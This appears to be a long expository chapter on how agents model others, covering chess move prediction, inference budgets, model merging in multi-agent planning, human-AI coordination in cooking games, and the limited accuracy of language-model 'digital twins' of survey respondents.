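A larger version of their model beat Maia-3 by 1.3 points on all positions and by 4.9 points in severe time trouble. But on the kinds of position that Maia-3's developers used for testing, it led by only 0.4 points. How much a detail seems to improve prediction can therefore depend on whether the test includes the situations where that detail matters.

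### How long the target thinks

Maia has to learn every human weakness from examples. A middle course keeps the assumption that the target is trying to reach a goal but adds a limit on how much it can think. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) developed a general way to do this in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*.

Their starting point is the usual model of imperfect rationality, which economists and roboticists call the Boltzmann model. It makes better actions more likely, but not certain:

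probability of an action ∝ exp(*β* × value of the action)

In the Boltzmann model, a high *β* describes a target that nearly always picks the best action, and a *β* of zero describes one that picks at random. But the model does not account for how hard the best action is to find. Jacob and colleagues imagine an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when both are easy to reach, but to the blue one when the route to the orange star is hard to work out, even if the orange star is no further away than before. The Boltzmann model predicts the same behaviour in both mazes.

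Jacob and colleagues instead treat the target as running a search that stops after a certain number of steps, called its inference budget. The modeller doesn't know the budget, so it averages over the possibilities:

probability of an action = sum over budgets *b* of [probability that the budget is *b* × probability of the action after *b* steps of search]

It then estimates each person or group's likely budgets from their past behaviour. Many search methods improve their answer step by step, so a single run of 20 steps also gives the answers for every shorter run. This avoids a separate calculation for every budget, which would take too long.

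In simulated mazes, the budget method predicted 44% of actions, compared with 20% for the Boltzmann model. That comparison favours the budget method because Jacob and colleagues generated the behaviour from agents that had fixed search budgets. With human data, the differences were small. In chess, a network that imitated human moves without any search was right 42.1% of the time. Adding a fixed amount of search raised this to 43.6%, and estimating a budget for each skill level raised it to 44.2%. The best existing alternative, which adjusts how the search explores instead of how long it runs, reached 43.8%. In a game where one player describes a colour and another picks it out, the budget method scored 84.0% against 83.9% for the Boltzmann model when Jacob and colleagues grouped players by skill, and did slightly worse when they grouped rounds by difficulty.

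The chess result from Jacob and colleagues seems to conflict with McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues' finding that adding search to Maia lowered its accuracy by 5 to 10 points. The results probably differ because Jacob and colleagues used a form of search that keeps the final choice close to what the imitating network predicts. Their method therefore depends on a learned model in chess and adds a little structure to it.

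The estimated budgets were larger for stronger players, against stronger opponents and in slower games, as one would expect. Beyond prediction, a modeller can use them to help players in a way that Maia can't. For example, if someone missed a move because they didn't look far enough ahead, it can give a hint at the point where their search usually stops.

### Learning from psychology experiments

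Chess models predict only chess. Centaur, which Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, is the most ambitious attempt to learn human behaviour across many tasks. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) describes how they fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on data from 160 psychology experiments. This dataset, Psych-101, records more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people, one trial at a time.

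This training improved predictions for people whose data Centaur had not seen, and also for new tasks and subject areas. The new tasks are the more important test, because a model can predict a new participant in a familiar experiment by learning what most people do in it, much as Maia learns common replies to common positions. To predict behaviour in an unfamiliar experiment, it must have learned something that applies beyond the experiments it was trained on. Even then, accurate predictions wouldn't show that Centaur makes choices the way people do, and a model that predicts correctly through a different process could fail without warning when conditions change.

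Other researchers have had similar results with smaller models. Kinzinger and Hartmann report that Kolluri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama on 2.9 million responses from 210 social-science experiments. On studies it had not been trained on, the model's answers matched the spread of human responses 12% better than those of GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model. This is evidence about predicting groups, however, since a model can reproduce the spread of answers without matching each answer to the person who gave it.

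In 2026 Binz and colleagues followed Centaur with Psych-201, a benchmark that measures how closely language models behave like people. They found that post-training, the later stage of training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant, consistently makes models less like people across several model families. Asking an ordinary chat model to play a particular person didn't improve its predictions of individuals either. Post-training may have this effect because it encourages good answers, and people in psychology experiments often don't choose well. Stockfish is a poor guide to human chess for the same reason. A shop that uses a standard AI assistant to predict its customers may therefore be starting with a model that post-training has made less like them.

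### A rational driver or a black box

All these learned models needed a great deal of data. A robot that has to predict the people around it may have little, and collecting more can be dangerous if the robot behaves badly while it learns. Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI*, asked when it is better to assume a rational human and when to learn from behaviour alone. (HRI stands for human-robot interaction.)

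Swamy and colleagues simulated a robot car sharing a three-lane road with a human driver, and gave the car two kinds of model of the driver. The structured model assumes that the driver weighs a few known concerns, such as making progress, staying in lane and avoiding other cars, and it learns only how much each one matters. The black-box model is a neural network that predicts the driver's next moves from what both cars have done and what the robot plans to do. Because the human driver was also simulated, they could make its behavior fit the structured model's assumptions exactly or depart from them.

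When the assumptions were correct, the structured model needed less data. It could also learn from recordings of the driver responding to other cars, before the robot had driven. The black-box model failed when it learned from such recordings, because its predictions influenced the robot's driving and led it into situations the recordings didn't cover, where the predictions were worse. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the number of steps ahead, so planning twice as far can quadruple it. The refund assistant would have the same problem if it learned from chats in which the shop paid in full, because none of them would show how customers respond to £20.

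The black-box model could fail to improve even as the robot collected more data from its own drives, because the robot never tried the most informative manoeuvres. The model needed examples of the driver reacting to a robot that was already driving well. Swamy and colleagues could supply these only because they had programmed the driver and could calculate the robot's best plan.

The structured model also held up surprisingly well when its assumptions were wrong, and it adapted better to new situations. But this wasn't always because it predicted the driver more accurately than the black box did. Some of its wrong predictions happened to lead the robot, which planned only a few steps ahead, to drive well. The effect was stronger in an earlier version of the experiment, where the robot came up behind a human driver and tried to get them to move out of its lane. Most wrong predictions still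 had the driver moving over, so the robot usually chose the right plan whichever model it used. Swamy and colleagues had to design a new task in which the robot's success depended on predicting the driver correctly.

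## The view that the decision sets the detail needed

On the third view, the robot car's harmless mistakes are not unusual, because a modeller needs to distinguish two possible targets only if confusing them would leave it worse off. To decide whether to offer £20, the shop's assistant needs to know whether the customer's chance of accepting is above 25%. The customer's reasons matter only if they move that chance across the 25% threshold or change what the assistant should do after she refuses.

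### The bully and the teacher

Pynadath and Marsella turned this idea into a procedure and tried it on a simulated classroom. A bully decides whether to pick on a victim while another student looks on. He wants to hurt the victim, make the onlooker laugh, and keep his power, which falls when the teacher punishes him. Different types of bully give these goals different weights, and each has to predict how the teacher will respond.

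The teacher has seven options. She can do nothing, or she can scold or punish the bully, the onlooker or the whole class. Her policy assigns one option to each of four situations, which differ in whether the bully picks on the victim and whether the onlooker laughs. That makes 7⁴, or 2,401, possible policies.

The bully assumes that the teacher cares to some degree about the power of each of the three students, and works out which policy would suit her best. If the three weights add up to 1 and he considers them in steps of 0.1, he has 66 candidate models of her. Steps of 0.01 would give him 5,151. Pynadath and Marsella give three rules for merging these candidates:

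- **Behavioural equivalence:** the bully merges two models if they predict the same policy.
- **Utility equivalence:** he merges them if mistaking one for the other costs him nothing, even though the teacher would behave differently. For example, two teachers might differ only in whether they punish the onlooker. If the onlooker will laugh anyway, the bully can ignore the difference.
- **Approximate utility equivalence:** he merges them if the mistake costs him no more than a set share of his expected payoff.

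They applied the rules to 66 types of bully. The table shows how many types needed each number of models.

| Merging rule | 1 model | 2 models | 3 models | 4 models | 5 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural equivalence | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 58 |
| Utility equivalence | 0 | 11 | 8 | 47 | 0 |
| Losses of up to 10% allowed | 7 | 45 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Losses of up to 100% allowed | 52 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

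Even in the same classroom with the same decision to make, how much detail a bully needs in his model of the teacher depends on what he wants. Seven types of bully can stop modelling the teacher if they accept a 10% loss. Fourteen types always need more than one model, because acting on the wrong one could leave them with a negative payoff.

Behavioural equivalence accounts for most of the reduction in the number of models here, because few policies make sense for the teacher. It would be pointless, for instance, to punish the bully when he behaves and let him off when he doesn't. Across all 4,356 pairings of a bully with a teacher, the teacher chose only eight of her 2,401 possible policies.

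The exact numbers apply only to this small example, as Pynadath and Marsella acknowledge. To find out whether two models are equivalent, the bully also first has to work out what each one predicts, so he saves effort only later, when he updates his beliefs and plans with the shorter list.

### When the models multiply

The bully makes one choice. A modeller that acts repeatedly has a harder problem, because the target learns and changes its mind along the way. For an agent on its own, the standard framework is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. This is a planning problem in which the agent can't see the true state of the world, so it assigns probabilities to the possible states and updates them after each observation. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005), in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*, extended it to the interactive POMDP, where the hidden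 state has two parts:

interactive state = (state of the physical world, model of the other agent)

The model of the other agent can be as simple as a set of action frequencies, or it can include beliefs and preferences.

Their example is a game in which two agents face the same two doors, one hiding gold and the other a tiger. Opening the door to the gold earns 10 points, and opening the door to the tiger loses 100. An agent can open a door, or give up one point to listen for a growl, which it places on the correct side 85% of the time. When either agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side, so earlier growls no longer help locate it. An agent that models the other can estimate when a door is likely to have opened, while one that treats the other as random noise has to discount all its old evidence a little.

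The difficulty is that the number of models grows at every step. In this game the target has three actions, and in the simplest models it can hear two things, so each model can turn into as many as six per step. Fifty models could become 10,800 after three steps.

*Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2012) shrinks this set in two ways. The first merges each group of behaviourally equivalent models by keeping one and giving it the whole group's probability. Zeng and Doshi proved that this never changes the modeller's best plan. Planning four steps ahead in the tiger game took 0.47 seconds with merging and 5.8 without. Planning eight steps ahead took 10.5 seconds with merging and ran out of memory without it.

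Their other method, action equivalence, merges models that predict the same action at the current step, even if they would differ later. There can then be no more groups than the target has actions, which is three in the tiger game. But a modeller that merges models this way can end up expecting sequences of actions that none of the original models would produce. For example, an agent with a strong hunch about where the tiger is and an agent with no idea may both listen now, but after one more growl only the first may open a door.

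Zeng and Doshi measured this in a simulated chase, where a drone tries to catch a fugitive before he reaches a safe house. On the smaller grid, the 30 candidate models of the fugitive fell into 16 behavioural groups. Action equivalence allows at most five groups, one for each action he can take. The times below are for planning the drone's moves. Both methods also saved time by not solving models whose beliefs were close to those of a model they had already solved.

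| Grid | Steps planned | Behavioural equivalence | Action equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 6 | 28 seconds | 19 seconds |
| 3 × 3 | 8 | 3 hours 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 5 × 5 | 6 | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| 5 × 5 | 8 | 11 hours 14 minutes | 42 minutes |

When the drone planned six steps ahead, it earned only about 57% as much reward with action equivalence as with the finer method on the small grid, and 62% as much on the large one. Those figures come from just 20 chases per method, but the loss is large. In the tiger game and a machine-repair problem, action equivalence produced equally good plans in less time. It probably does worse in the chase because the drone has to head off the fugitive several moves in advance, and by then the merged models have diverged.

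### A wrong model or no model

The fugitive's true model was always on the drone's list, an advantage that real modellers often lack. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, studied what happens when a modeller has only one model of its opponent and that model is wrong. They used a simple war game in which two armies compete for points on a map. Some opponents were rule-based commanders that differed mainly in the odds they required before attacking.

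One of the programs they tested planned by making random changes to a sequence of up to four orders and keeping any change that improved the expected result. The table shows the share of games it won. When it had no model, the program assumed that the enemy would never make another move.

| Model of the opponent | Against a cautious commander (attacks at 10 to 1) | Against a bolder commander (attacks at 3 to 1) | Average against 13 players |
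|---|---|---|---|
| The cautious commander | 57.0% | 55.0% | 53.9% |
| The bolder commander | 48.0% | 65.4% | 51.7% |
| None | 53.2% | 62.8% | 57.0% |

The right model gave the best result against each commander, but using no model gave the best result across all of them. With 500 games per pairing, some of these gaps are within the margin of error. A larger test, with 2,000 games per setting, gave similar results. Against the cautious commander, a model helped only if its estimate of the required odds was 9 or 10 to 1. With lower estimates, the program did better by assuming that the enemy would stay still. Errors about when the commander would retreat made no significant difference.

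Another program used tree search, which explores many possible continuations and spends most of its effort on the next order. Against the cautious commander, this program did better with any model, however wrong, than with none. Against the whole field, it did best when it assumed that the opponent planned the same way it did.

So the same error could ruin one planner's game and leave another's almost unharmed. Goodman and Lucas suspected that the error hurt the first program because its four-order plans relied on predictions further into the future. Shortening the plans to a single order reduced the damage but didn't remove it, and they could not fully explain the rest. Their results fit the third view because the accuracy a modeller needs depends partly on how it plans. But neither program had a way to identify in advance which errors would hurt it, which is a practical weakness of the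 view.

### Poker without a model of the opponent

In some games a player doesn't need to model the individual opponent at all. If two players have exactly opposed interests, each has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees a certain average result whatever the other does. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose at random, which guarantees breaking even on average.

Goodman and Lucas count programs that approximate an equilibrium for Texas Hold'em poker among the major successes of this approach. Such a program needs no information about its particular opponent. Many mistakes in poker lose money even when the other player isn't trying to exploit them, so the program can win by playing soundly against people who make them.

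An equilibrium strategy gives up the extra profit from exploiting an opponent's particular weakness. Suppose someone plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. At £1 a game, the equilibrium player, who chooses each move at random with equal probability, breaks even on average, while a player who always chooses paper gains an average of £25 per 100 games. But an opponent who notices can switch to scissors and win every game, a risk the equilibrium player avoids. The poker programs also need a great deal of computation beforehand, using a simplified version of the game.

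Assuming perfect play is safe against a rival but not with a partner. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) shows this with two small games. In the competitive game, a program that assumes its rival will play perfectly chooses a move that should earn it 3 points. The rival makes a mistake and the program gets 7, although overestimating a rival can mean missing some points. In the cooperative game, the program counts on its partner to help it reach the best outcome, worth 8 points to each. The partner makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible result.

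### Cooking with a stranger

Carroll and colleagues tested this in a game based on *Overcooked*, where two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it, as often as they can. Programs that had trained only with copies of themselves, or with other programs, did very well together but much worse with people. In a ring-shaped kitchen, for example, they would only go round in one direction, and kept bumping into a human partner until the person gave way.

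The researchers then trained a program with a crude model that imitated human players. They built the model from about 16 recorded games per kitchen, and it got stuck so often that they added a rule to make it move at random whenever that happened. Even so, in a study with 60 people, the program trained with this model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in two.

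A planner that calculated its moves from the same kind of model was far more fragile. It worked well when it had the exact model of its partner, but it got stuck in loops when the partner was a second model built from the other half of the same human data. As in the war game, whether a rough model was good enough depended on the kind of decision-maker using it.

Carroll and colleagues considered whether the human model had helped only because it was erratic, which forced the program to cope with more situations. They thought this unlikely, but later work suggests that training with varied partners can provide much of the benefit they had sought from human data. In fictitious co-play, researchers train many programs separately, save copies of each at early, middle and late stages as partners of different skill, and then train a new program to work with all of them.

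Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied the kitchens as well as the partners in training. When 73 people played in two kitchens new to the program, it scored higher than five earlier methods, four of which had trained in those kitchens. The comparison didn't include a program trained with a model of human players, so it doesn't rule out that human data would help. In a 40-person study in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), training with varied, imperfect partners also carried over to play with people. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), a program that had practised with partners following different conventions outscored expert human partners in the ring-shaped kitchen.

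Zhang and colleagues' program formed a rough model of its partner. In training, it had to predict what the kitchen would look like next, which depends on what the partner does. Its internal state came to reflect how skilled the partner was, but not the finer intentions behind particular moves. In one situation, the program used this information to decide where to put its onion. It chose the nearest pot if its partner was skilled, and otherwise used the onion to fill another pot so that at least one soup would get made. The partner's skill affected what the program should do, and the program learned to track it without being told to.

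Variety among practice partners helps only if it covers the differences that matter. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. A program trained by fictitious co-play added onions to the tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. Its practice partners worked in different ways, but they had all been trained to score as highly as possible, which meant making onion soup.

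### When merged models come apart

The tomato case illustrates the main risk of the third view, which is that a modeller that keeps only what matters for one decision may lack what it needs for the next. In the bully example, a small change is enough to cause this problem.

Pynadath and Marsella describe a bully who cares only about hurting the victim. He has no reason to distinguish a strict teacher, who would punish him, from a lenient one, who wouldn't, because he doesn't mind the loss of power that punishment brings. For example, picking on the victim might be worth 5 points to him and leaving the victim alone 0, whichever teacher he has. If one payoff changed so that he minded being punished, he could have a reason to distinguish the two teachers.

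| Cost of punishment | Payoff from bullying, lenient teacher | Payoff from bullying, strict teacher | Loss from mistaking the strict teacher for the lenient one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 5 | −3 | 3 |

With a penalty of 3, he should still bully under either teacher, so merging the two models does him no harm. Once the penalty passes 5, he should behave under the strict teacher, so the two models now lead to different choices. If he keeps only the lenient model, he loses 3 points whenever the teacher is strict, and if he keeps only the strict one, he misses out on 5 points whenever she is lenient. He also can't easily correct the mistake, because he has stopped recording the evidence he would need to work out which teacher he has.

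Behaviourally equivalent models are safer because they make the same predictions whatever the modeller wants, but even their predictions can differ in a new situation. One teacher might leave the bully alone because she likes him, and another because she thinks punishment wouldn't deter him. If the school starts letting teachers move a victim to another class, the second teacher will probably do it and the first may not.

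The shop's assistant has the same weakness. If the staff cost of handling a refusal rose from £10 to £30, the small offer would be worth making only when the chance of acceptance was above 50%. An assistant that had recorded only "above 25%" for each customer would have to estimate those chances again.

The agent being modeled can also change. *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025) tested a program in a cooking game where its partner changed halfway through. One version could not revise its model of the original partner once it had formed one, and its score fell in the second half.

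Merging also can't help if the right model was never on the list. In all 66 of the bully's models, the teacher cares only about the students' power, so none of them describes a teacher who mainly wants to avoid complaints from parents. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Diversifying Agent's Behaviors in Interactive Decision Models*, address this by recombining parts of known behaviours into new ones and keeping a varied selection, to make the list more likely to include the right model. This conflicts with the aim of merging, which is to make the list as short as possible. A modeller that faces one known decision can merge aggressively, but one that will face many unknown decisions has reason to keep details it doesn't yet need.

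### When better predictions lead to worse decisions

If a model's accuracy matters only when it affects decisions, some of the model's errors should be harmless. Pynadath, Wang and Marsella (2013), in *Are you thinking what I'm thinking?*, looked for such errors in games between 240 people and a program that negotiated over territory. The program knew the odds of winning a war and wrongly assumed that the people knew them too.

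In one version, the program predicted that people would attack whenever it rejected their offer, but they attacked only 43% of the time. On average, it ended up with 76.5% of the territory when it avoided war and 57.7% when it didn't. Pynadath and colleagues point out that it could have won more by holding out for higher offers if it had accounted for the chance that people might not attack. The error therefore still reduced its payoff, even though the program did better than it predicted. In another version, where a battle followed every rejected offer, the program won less territory the more people departed from its predictions.

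The online essay *More accurate models can be worse* makes the stronger claim that improving a model's accuracy can make an agent act worse. It considers AI systems with two parts, a model trained to predict the world and an actor that uses the model to pursue a goal. Training rewards the model for general accuracy, whether or not the actor needs it. In the essay's example, a villain steals a hungry tourist's map and replaces it with a book that lists who lives in every house in the city. The book contains far more information than the map, but it lists no restaurants.

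The essay uses a second story to argue that a more accurate model can be worse even on average across many possible goals. The tourist is now in a locked room that will kill anyone who enters the wrong password, and trades the book, which contains the password, for a whole library about the killing machinery. Since almost any goal requires getting out alive, the library is worse than the book for nearly all of them.

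A commenter objects that a model can only be accurate on some set of questions, and that the map is the more accurate of the two on the tourist's questions. This seems right, but it narrows the claim more than it refutes it. Developers usually measure accuracy on a general sample of data, because they don't know in advance what the actor will ask. A digital twin could predict the wording, tone and timing of the customer's reply far better than a single acceptance rate does, and still be wrong about whether her chance of accepting is above 25%.

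Another commenter gives the example of database software, which estimates how much work each way of running a search would take and picks the one that needs the least. More detailed statistics occasionally lead it to pick a worse one. This can happen when two errors had been cancelling out and the added detail corrects only one of them. Suppose customers in general accept £20 about 40% of the time. This customer's anger lowers her chance by 30 points and her flight on Friday raises it by 20, so the true figure is 30% and the small offer is worth making. With a model that includes neither fact, the shop estimates 40% and makes the offer. With a model that includes only her anger, it estimates 10% and pays in full, which costs £2 more on average. Adding the flight would correct the decision.

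A modeller that weighs its evidence correctly can't do worse on average by learning one more fact if learning it uses no resources, since it could always ignore the fact. The exception is when others respond to what it knows. One commenter imagines a powerful being that wants the password to a vault and threatens only people who it predicts know the password. The shop could face a milder version of this problem. If customers find out that its assistant can predict who will settle for £20, they have a reason to seem harder to please.

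## Does more information about a person improve predictions of that person?

A digital twin is a language model that imitates one real person. Researchers can directly test whether more detail improves its accuracy by removing some of the information about the person and measuring how much the twin's score falls.

### Two hopeful results

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built models of 1,052 Americans, each from a two-hour spoken interview. An AI interviewer asked about their life story, family, health, work and politics. It followed a script that sociologists had written for another project and added its own follow-up questions. The average participant spoke about 6,500 words. To predict a person's answer to a survey question, the researchers gave GPT-4o the whole transcript in its prompt and told it to imitate that person.

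On 177 questions from the General Social Survey, the models matched 68.9% of people's answers. The same people took the survey again two weeks later and matched 81.3% of their own earlier answers, so the models were about 85% as accurate as the people themselves. Models given only a person's age, gender, race and political ideology reached 71% on this relative measure, and models given a paragraph the person had written about themselves reached 70%.

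Twin-2K-500 replaced the interview with answers to more than 500 survey questions. Its twins predicted people's answers with 72% accuracy, which is 88% of people's own consistency when they answered the same questions again. But as Peng and colleagues point out, that first test didn't compare the twins with models given only demographic facts, and the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people. Both projects also relied mostly on well-known surveys and experiments, which may have been in the language models' training data.

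### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues asked Twin-2K-500 participants new questions in 19 preregistered studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as misinformation, privacy, hiring algorithms, luxury goods and taxes. 1,784 people took part, each in seven or eight studies on average.

Each person's twin then answered the same questions. The twin was GPT-4.1 with the person's answers to the earlier 500 questions in its prompt, about 128,000 characters. More than half of those questions measured personality, and the rest covered demographics, reasoning ability, economic preferences and common biases. The researchers compared the twins with the same model given less information, and with random answers.

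| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

On accuracy, the 500 answers added almost nothing. The gain over 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance, and the gain over no information at all was statistically significant but only 0.014. The correlation improved more. (It is above zero even without personal information because people sometimes saw different versions of a question.)

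A correlation of 0.197 is still low. Suppose the shop picks two customers at random and uses their twins to guess which will rate an offer higher. If ratings and predictions both follow a bell curve, the guess will be right about 56% of the time, compared with about 55% using demographic facts alone and 50% for a coin toss.

The two measures give different results because a model can rank people well and still get the level of their answers wrong, as in the example of the five customers. On one question, about feeling a lack of control, the full information raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 but the accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins often got the level wrong, and their average answer differed significantly from the people's average for 105 of the 164 outcomes.

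Park and colleagues report much higher correlations, such as 0.78 for personality traits, but these are correlations across questions for one person at a time, so they aren't comparable with the correlation of 0.197. In a later analysis of the interview data, predictions from models given only demographic facts had a correlation of 0.73 with people's personality traits, but their average error was 0.65 points on a five-point scale, the same as from predicting the sample average for everyone.

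### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues also looked for patterns in the twins' mistakes and found five:

- Twins aren't individual enough. Their answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average twin's answer was 0.175 away from that of the model with no personal information, and 0.252 away from that of the person it was supposed to imitate.
- They rely on stereotypes. Their answers were closer still, at 0.132, to those of the model that knew only demographic facts.
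- They represent some groups better than others. Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, and moderate politics and religious attendance.
- They lean towards certain opinions. Twins trusted other people more than their human counterparts did, accepted hiring algorithms more readily and found online ad targeting less intrusive.
- They are too rational and know too much. On factual questions, such as those about fees and surcharges, twins did much better than people.

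Some of the twins' errors look like recall of published research. In one study, making a green energy plan the default made people more likely to end up on it, but a default did not affect whether they agreed to donate their organs. The twins showed no effect for green energy and a strong one for organ donation, the subject of a classic experiment. In another study, a prompt to think about accuracy made the twins, but not the people, favour true headlines over false ones when deciding what to share. The twins' result matches earlier research.

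### Old opinions and new situations

Li, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *HugAgent*, compared two tasks a twin might have to do: working out what a person already thinks and predicting how that person will respond to something new. They used data from 54 people on healthcare, surveillance cameras and zoning (the rules on what may be built where). Each person filled in a questionnaire and talked to a chatbot that asked for their reasons.

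In the first task, a model reads the conversation and infers a view the person already holds, such as whether more reliable technology makes cameras more acceptable. In the second, it predicts the person's response to a change, such as a rule that footage is kept for only two days and checked only after a problem. It also predicts how much reasons like privacy would then matter to them. A prediction in the second task counts as correct if it is within two points of the person's answer on a ten-point scale, or within one point on a five-point scale.

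| Prediction from | Present belief | Response to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 51.9% | 43.1% |
| The most common answer | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4o with demographic facts only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o with the person's views on another topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4o with the person's views on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| The best system tested | 77.6% | 68.6% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 84.8% | 85.7% |

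The bottom row is a rough estimate because it comes from only 13 people. If it is accurate, the best systems closed about 62% of the gap between the accuracy of always giving the most common answer and the level of human consistency for present beliefs, but only 38% for responses to a change. Several models scored 58% or 59% on the harder task, about the same as always giving the most common answer, although their average error was smaller.

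The main difficulty was recognising that a person would change their mind at all. On healthcare, GPT-4o was 49% accurate in judging whether an opinion would change and 89% accurate in judging the direction of a change.

Longer conversations didn't steadily improve predictions. Accuracy in predicting present beliefs rose by about five points between five exchanges and the full conversation, though with wide uncertainty. Accuracy in predicting responses to a change never moved by more than one point. Length made no difference in 43% of cases (one person on one topic), and the full conversation was the best length for only 2 of the 54 people on each topic. Many people gave their decisive reasons early, and removing or moving those exchanges hurt predictions more than replacing later ones with unrelated text. On two of the topics, longer conversations also made a model more confident in its wrong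 predictions.

The subject of the conversation mattered far more than its length. Given a person's views on a different topic, GPT-4o inferred their current beliefs no better than it did from demographic facts. If it had formed a general picture of how the person reasons, their views on zoning should have helped it predict their views on surveillance cameras. Li and colleagues conclude that the models match associations within a topic rather than model a consistent individual. The sample is small and the models date from 2025 or earlier, but neither limitation easily explains a drop of 16 points.

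### Why 500 answers add so little

People's inconsistency can't account for much of the mega-study's result. By the square-root rule, 0.197 would be the noise ceiling only if people's answers correlated with their own retest answers at about 0.04. Inconsistency matters more in some other tasks. When Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games for real money, people's choices two weeks apart differed by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting that everyone would make the average choice gave an error of 0.28, which leaves a better model little room to improve.

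Another possibility is that the 500 answers don't contain the information a modeller needs. Peng and colleagues tested this by giving the same data to XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees. Unlike a twin, XGBoost needs some people's real answers to a question before it can predict anyone else's. Its correlation stayed below 0.29 even when it was trained on 650 people. The 500 answers therefore probably contain little information about the new questions, although 650 people is a small sample for finding patterns in 500 inputs, and a better method might find more. The comparison also makes the twins' performance look better, because they matched the correlation of XGBoost trained on about 180 people without seeing any human answers to the new questions.

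The language model may also make poor use of the information it has. *Answering the persona, not the person* (Suchecki and Florès, 2026) offers a way to separate this problem from missing data. The study used 14,000 people in 28 countries from the European Social Survey. Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, received 31 facts about each person, including their personal values, and answered 15 attitude questions as that person. Suchecki and Florès also used a regression to estimate the average answer of real people with each profile.

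Both explanations are partly right. The regression's estimates correlated at 0.44 with people's real answers, which is roughly the most that these 31 facts can support, so the remaining differences between people must come from things the profile leaves out. But the language models' answers correlated at only 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, well below what the profile made possible.

The models did better at predicting how a typical person with a given profile would answer. Their answers correlated with the regression's estimates at 0.59 and 0.55. But the profile explained 70% of the variation in Gemini's answers and 73% in GPT-5-mini's, compared with 19% in people's answers, a problem Suchecki and Florès call over-determination. For example, the models will mostly give the same answer about a refund for two customers of the same age, income and values, even when the customers themselves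 disagree.

The models also relied on only a few of the facts, especially those close in meaning to the question. When the researchers withheld the three most influential facts for each question, GPT-5-mini's profiles explained only about half as much variation as before. On average, its answers bunched more tightly around the most common response instead of becoming more varied to reflect the missing information. Asking the same question repeatedly didn't restore the missing variation either, because the model's answers varied only 12% as much from run to run as people with similar profiles vary from one another.

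*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) uses a person's own text to predict their answers to personality questionnaires, and compares these predictions with general expectations about how people score. Many of the predictions stayed close to the population average or to the model's default, which can keep the average error low even when the predictions reflect little about the individual. The study therefore also examined people with unusually high or low scores. Clear signs of individual prediction appeared only for certain models and traits, most convincingly with GPT-4.

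### When more detail does help

Defenders of twins have a good reply in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park and colleagues' late-2026 revision of their interview study. They replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5 and added a version that combined each interview with the person's other survey answers. To make the test harder, they dropped 27 survey questions that nearly repeated an interview question. The last column below gives each method's completeness, with the most common answer as the naive rule and people's own consistency as the best achievable score.

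| Prediction from | Accuracy on 150 questions | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 0% |
| Demographic facts | 60.4% | 5% |
| Interview with 80% removed | 67.1% | 39% |
| Full interview | 69.4% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 79% |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 100% |

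On these questions, more detail improves accuracy, though with diminishing returns. The first fifth of the interview material provided most of the benefit. A bullet-point summary of the interview reached 68.7%, almost as high as the full transcript, so the gain came mainly from what people said rather than how they said it. Newer models also seem to help. On the original 177 questions, interview-based accuracy rose from 68.9% with GPT-4o to 72.4% with Opus 5.5.

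The extra data also made the twins more individual. With only demographic facts, Opus 5.5 gave the same answer as a version with no personal information 75% of the time, and the same answer as the real person 61% of the time. With interviews and surveys, the first figure fell to 64% and the second rose to 73%. Across eight measures of distortion, the combined data closed a median of 53.5% of the gap between demographic models and real people, and fine-tuning closed 69%.

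But none of this improved the predictions for the economic games. The average error was 0.27 with demographic facts and 0.29 with all the information, about the same as predicting the average choice. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 0.24, but by predicting the same answer for nearly everyone.

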